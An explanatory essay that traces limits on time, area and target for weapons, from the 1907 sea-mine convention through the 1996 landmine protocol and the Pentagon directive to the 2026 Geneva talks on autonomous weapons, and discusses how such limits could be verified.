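Governments could agree on rules that forbid an air force to loosen a weapon's limits by changing an order. They have had such rules for mines since 1907, some with exact figures. No treaty yet sets specific limits for autonomous weapons in general.

### Sea mines in 1907

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905 kept sinking Chinese boats after the fighting ended. In 1907 governments agreed on Hague Convention VIII, which covers mines that explode when a ship touches them. Article 1 forbids navies to lay drifting mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person laying them loses control. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

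The one-hour rule also indirectly limits the area. A two-knot current carries a mine less than four kilometres in an hour, so the crew can estimate which ships might meet it.

The convention is much weaker on anchored mines that stay in place. Navies must "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time, but the convention does not say how long. If a navy stops watching a minefield, it must warn shipowners about the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. Article 2 forbids laying these mines off an enemy's coast with the sole aim of stopping merchant ships, so a navy can get round the rule by naming a second aim. The convention also applies only in wars where every belligerent is a party, and its wording does not cover mines that respond to noise or magnetism.

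### Landmines in 1996

The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines gives an army two ways to limit the anti-personnel mines it lays by hand. It can put them in a marked area, keep civilians out with fences and guards, and clear the mines before it leaves. Otherwise, the mines must destroy themselves and have a backup that switches them off. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must always have both mechanisms, since they land on unfenced ground.

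Under the protocol, no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With the backup, such as a battery that runs down, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 activated mines could therefore leave 1,000 unexploded after 30 days and ten still working after 120 days without breaking the rule.

The protocol has a special rule for mines that throw their fragments in one direction, such as the American Claymore. Troops may use them without a fence or a timer for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays very close and keeps civilians away.

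Scattered anti-vehicle mines need these mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and have no maximum failure rate. None of the figures improves the target profile, so a farmer can still set off a mine that meets all of them.

Many governments thought the protocol too weak, and in 1997 they agreed outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines completely. The United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined the ban. Several European states have recently left it because of Russian threats, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Those that belong to the 1996 protocol must still follow its limits, so its rules on fences and timers matter more than they did a few years ago.

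The negotiators could agree on figures partly because a buried mine poses much the same danger in one field as in another. A single figure for loitering munitions would be harder to set, because a half-hour limit on loitering may be far too long over a town and needlessly short over an empty sea.

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version still seems to be in force, although the president ordered an update in June 2026. The directive requires testers to check that a weapon completes its attacks within a time period, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before it continues. The original 2012 version had a similar rule but mentioned only the time period.

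The directive sets no maximum duration or area, so this rule does not prevent a commander from giving reckless orders. A commander who intends a nine-hour search of 400 square kilometres satisfies the rule if the weapon stays within those limits, though the attack may still break the law of war.

The directive's main strength is that it applies long before a commander draws a box. Engineers must build the weapon so that it can respect limits, and senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. Certain supervised weapons that defend bases and ships are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. The directive is an internal policy, so it gives other states no rights, and the department can rewrite it without asking them.

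### What the Red Cross proposes

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would require human supervision of all other autonomous weapons and limit their types of target and the duration, area and scale of their use, including the number of attacks. It would also limit the situations in which they are used, to keep them away from civilians and civilian objects.

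The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) turned part of this into draft clauses in August. One would ban weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is how the mine treaties define an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC believes such weapons would risk serious violations in almost all realistic combat situations. It also fears that police would start using them, or that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

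The other clause would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to its normal route. A weapon launched while the soldiers were aboard might strike after they had left. Drafts of the Geneva text still contained this restriction in December 2025, but it was gone by July 2026.

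### The text of September 2026

In the early hours of 5 September 2026 (officially 4 September, because the chair had stopped the clock), the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report with "elements of an instrument", meaning possible parts of later rules. The text is not binding, according to the Reuters story *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* in The Straits Times.

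The report describes autonomous weapons by what they can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on the last day how the group understood part of that description. A weapon falls into the category if it chooses which objects to attack within a class, but not merely because it attacks a specific group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation. Amoroso and Tamburrini drew a similar distinction for the Brimstone missile, between tanks the attacker has already identified and any tank inside a kill box.

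The limits themselves have an older source. In 2023 the same group had already agreed that, when necessary, states "should" limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The draft that delegates debated in the last week of talks kept those four items. It had also named the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself, until the chair suggested leaving that out. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, shows how far apart governments were:

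- Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the number of attacks back. Norway pointed out that a weapon which must get new permission after a set number stays closer to what its commander intended.
- Denmark welcomed the deletion.
- China wanted to keep only the types of target, because it found limits on duration and area too restrictive for different kinds of battle.

The verbs were just as contentious. The draft stated that control and human judgement "are needed", then listed measures, including that users "can limit" these things. The ICRC read this as requiring that people be able to set the limits, but not that they always do so. Bangladesh objected that such wording could turn essential safeguards into options. Israel wanted to weaken it further by adding "where appropriate", and Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations.

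Other parts of the text used stronger words. Before the adoption, Türkiye listed six paragraphs that used "must" and stated for the record that these only reflect duties a state already has. Its list, which was not meant to be complete, did not include the paragraph with the control measures. The chair had removed another paragraph, which Austria recalled had dealt with manufacturing, among other matters. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations, according to a second transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

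Delegates cut more in the final hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes much of this to Russia and the United States. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Predictability is the worst loss for boxed autonomy, because people need to foresee how a weapon will behave to choose sensible limits for it.

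Delegations assessed the adopted text at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil confirmed that the text contains a baseline of measures for control and human judgement, but regretted that it does not clearly recognise the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Panama complained that some of the practical guidance on applying control had gone. These statements show that a list of measures survived, but not that each of the four limits survived in the draft's words.

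France's delegate also said that more expert work was needed on missing elements, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Türkiye had still been commenting on what appears to be the provision setting those limits on the last afternoon of the talks. Without such a rule, this text would not prohibit the software from enlarging a ten-kilometre box set by a commander.

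The table compares the limits in these rules and proposals. Its last row shows the September draft that governments debated, and the final wording may differ.

| Rule or proposal | Target | Area | Time | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | No mining of enemy coasts solely to stop merchant ships | Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose | One hour for drifting mines after control ends; no figure for anchored ones | Binding on parties |
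| Mines protocol, 1996, for anti-personnel mines | No requirement to tell soldiers from civilians by sensor | A marked, guarded area for mines without timers | 30 days to self-destruct and 120 days with the backup, outside such areas | Binding on parties |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Whatever the commander intends | Whatever the commander intends | Whatever the commander intends | US internal policy |
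| ICRC proposals | Objects military by nature, never people | Limited, with no civilians or civilian objects present | Limited, no figure | Proposed treaty |
| Geneva draft, September 2026 | Users "can limit" types | Users "can limit" geographical scope | Users "can limit" duration | Not binding |

### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which met from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Shortly beforehand, Human Rights Watch (2026) announced with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots that campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama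 Press, an Afghan news agency, which cites Reuters. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could have blocked the plan.

Instead, the conference gave the experts another two years. They are to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and, in 2028, recommend what legal form it should take, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. It could become a binding protocol or a political declaration. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", as its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

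Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A News reports that the ICRC also noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The Assembly can start negotiations by a vote, so states that want a treaty could go there. In den Bosch had warned in March that some states might pursue a treaty outside the CCW if the talks failed.

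### Why states disagree

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that there is no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Russia also argued that the weapons can reduce harm in war. Israel likewise considers existing law sufficient. The United States praised the September text but wanted more years of expert work on how the law applies, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice.

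Austria replied that without common rules, every government will interpret the law for itself. That concern is well founded because lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, whether a class of radars counts as a specific target, and who must be able to call off a strike. Two governments can therefore both promise to obey existing law and still approve very different boxes.

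A more practical objection, which China raised about duration and area, is that no limit suits every battle. The draft set no maximum for either, as the ICRC had noted earlier in the same debate, so a commander could still choose a large box at sea and a small one near a village. This meets the objection, but it also means a government could have complied by setting a limit so wide that it excluded almost nothing. To prevent that, a rule would need figures, like those in the rules on mines, or a test such as the ICRC's demand that no civilians be present.

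Some states mainly feared that "control" would come to mean watching the weapon constantly. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operational parameters, and decisions at planning and activation. This comes close to defending boxed autonomy, though Israel wanted the limits to be optional. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where an incoming threat may leave only seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which people can no longer abort its attack, although software on board an autonomous weapon might still be able to.

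Norway accepted that a judgement before activation may sometimes be enough. But it argued that the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change, and that they must then be able to act on their new judgement. It did not think this requires constant direct control.

Pakistan explained the difference as one between care and capacity. If the law requires only care, a commander who studies the map conscientiously has complied, even if the weapon then exceeds the limits. If it requires capacity, the weapon must also be able to follow the commander's decision. The second standard is better for boxed autonomy, because limits are useless if the weapon cannot stay within them.

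The last dispute is about who would join. Singapore warned that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states that build and use these weapons stayed outside it. Supporters answer that weapons are developing faster than diplomacy, as Brazil's ambassador complained in November. Each side can find some evidence in the ban on anti-personnel mines. Most of the world joined without the largest military powers, but several members left when they felt threatened by a neighbour that had never signed.

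### Checking limits set in software

If states agreed that a munition may search at most 25 square kilometres for at most half an hour, an inspector could not confirm either limit by looking at the munition. Even if the inspector read its software, the army could load a new mission file the next day.

Mines are easier to check, because an inspector could set a sample aside and count how many still work after 120 days. But the inspector would have to test about 3,000 mines and find none still working to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than one in a thousand does. The 1996 protocol relies on annual reports and consultations between governments and provides for no inspections. If states accepted so little checking of a clockwork or electronic timer, they will probably resist intrusive checks on targeting software. Türkiye has already put on record that nothing in the September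 text requires anyone to share source code or training data.

Some limits could be physical. A munition whose battery lasts twenty minutes cannot search for longer than that, whatever its software allows, and an inspector can measure the battery's capacity. But a small battery limits how far the munition can fly to its target, as well as how long it can search. No physical part can limit the type of target in the same way, because a camera that detects tanks will also detect buses.

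For the other limits, an army could keep sealed records of the kind that the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 to show that people had controlled an attack. Before each launch, the army would save the mission file, which contains the map of the box, the time limit and the target profile. It would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and send only the hash to a neutral body. If a strike killed civilians, the army would hand over the file, and the body could check that it matched the hash. The enemy would learn nothing before the mission, and the army would have to reveal only the files for disputed strikes.

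An army could cheat by depositing the codes of ten different files and later producing whichever file looked best, so the body would have to accept only one code for each numbered munition. It would also need evidence that the munition had actually used that file, perhaps from a tamper-resistant recorder on board, though the recorder might not survive the explosion. An army could also refuse to open its records, which would look suspicious but would not prove a violation.

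Outsiders can get some evidence of whether a weapon stayed within its limits from the strikes themselves. If an army publicly declares a zone and a period, as navies do with minefields, anyone can see whether a munition strikes outside them, but the enemy also learns where to avoid placing its radars. Wreckage may reveal more, like the readable software that investigators found in the drone from Zaporizhzhia, but an army can encrypt its target profiles to hide them. Evidence from a strike may help to punish a violation, but it comes too late to protect the people in the box.
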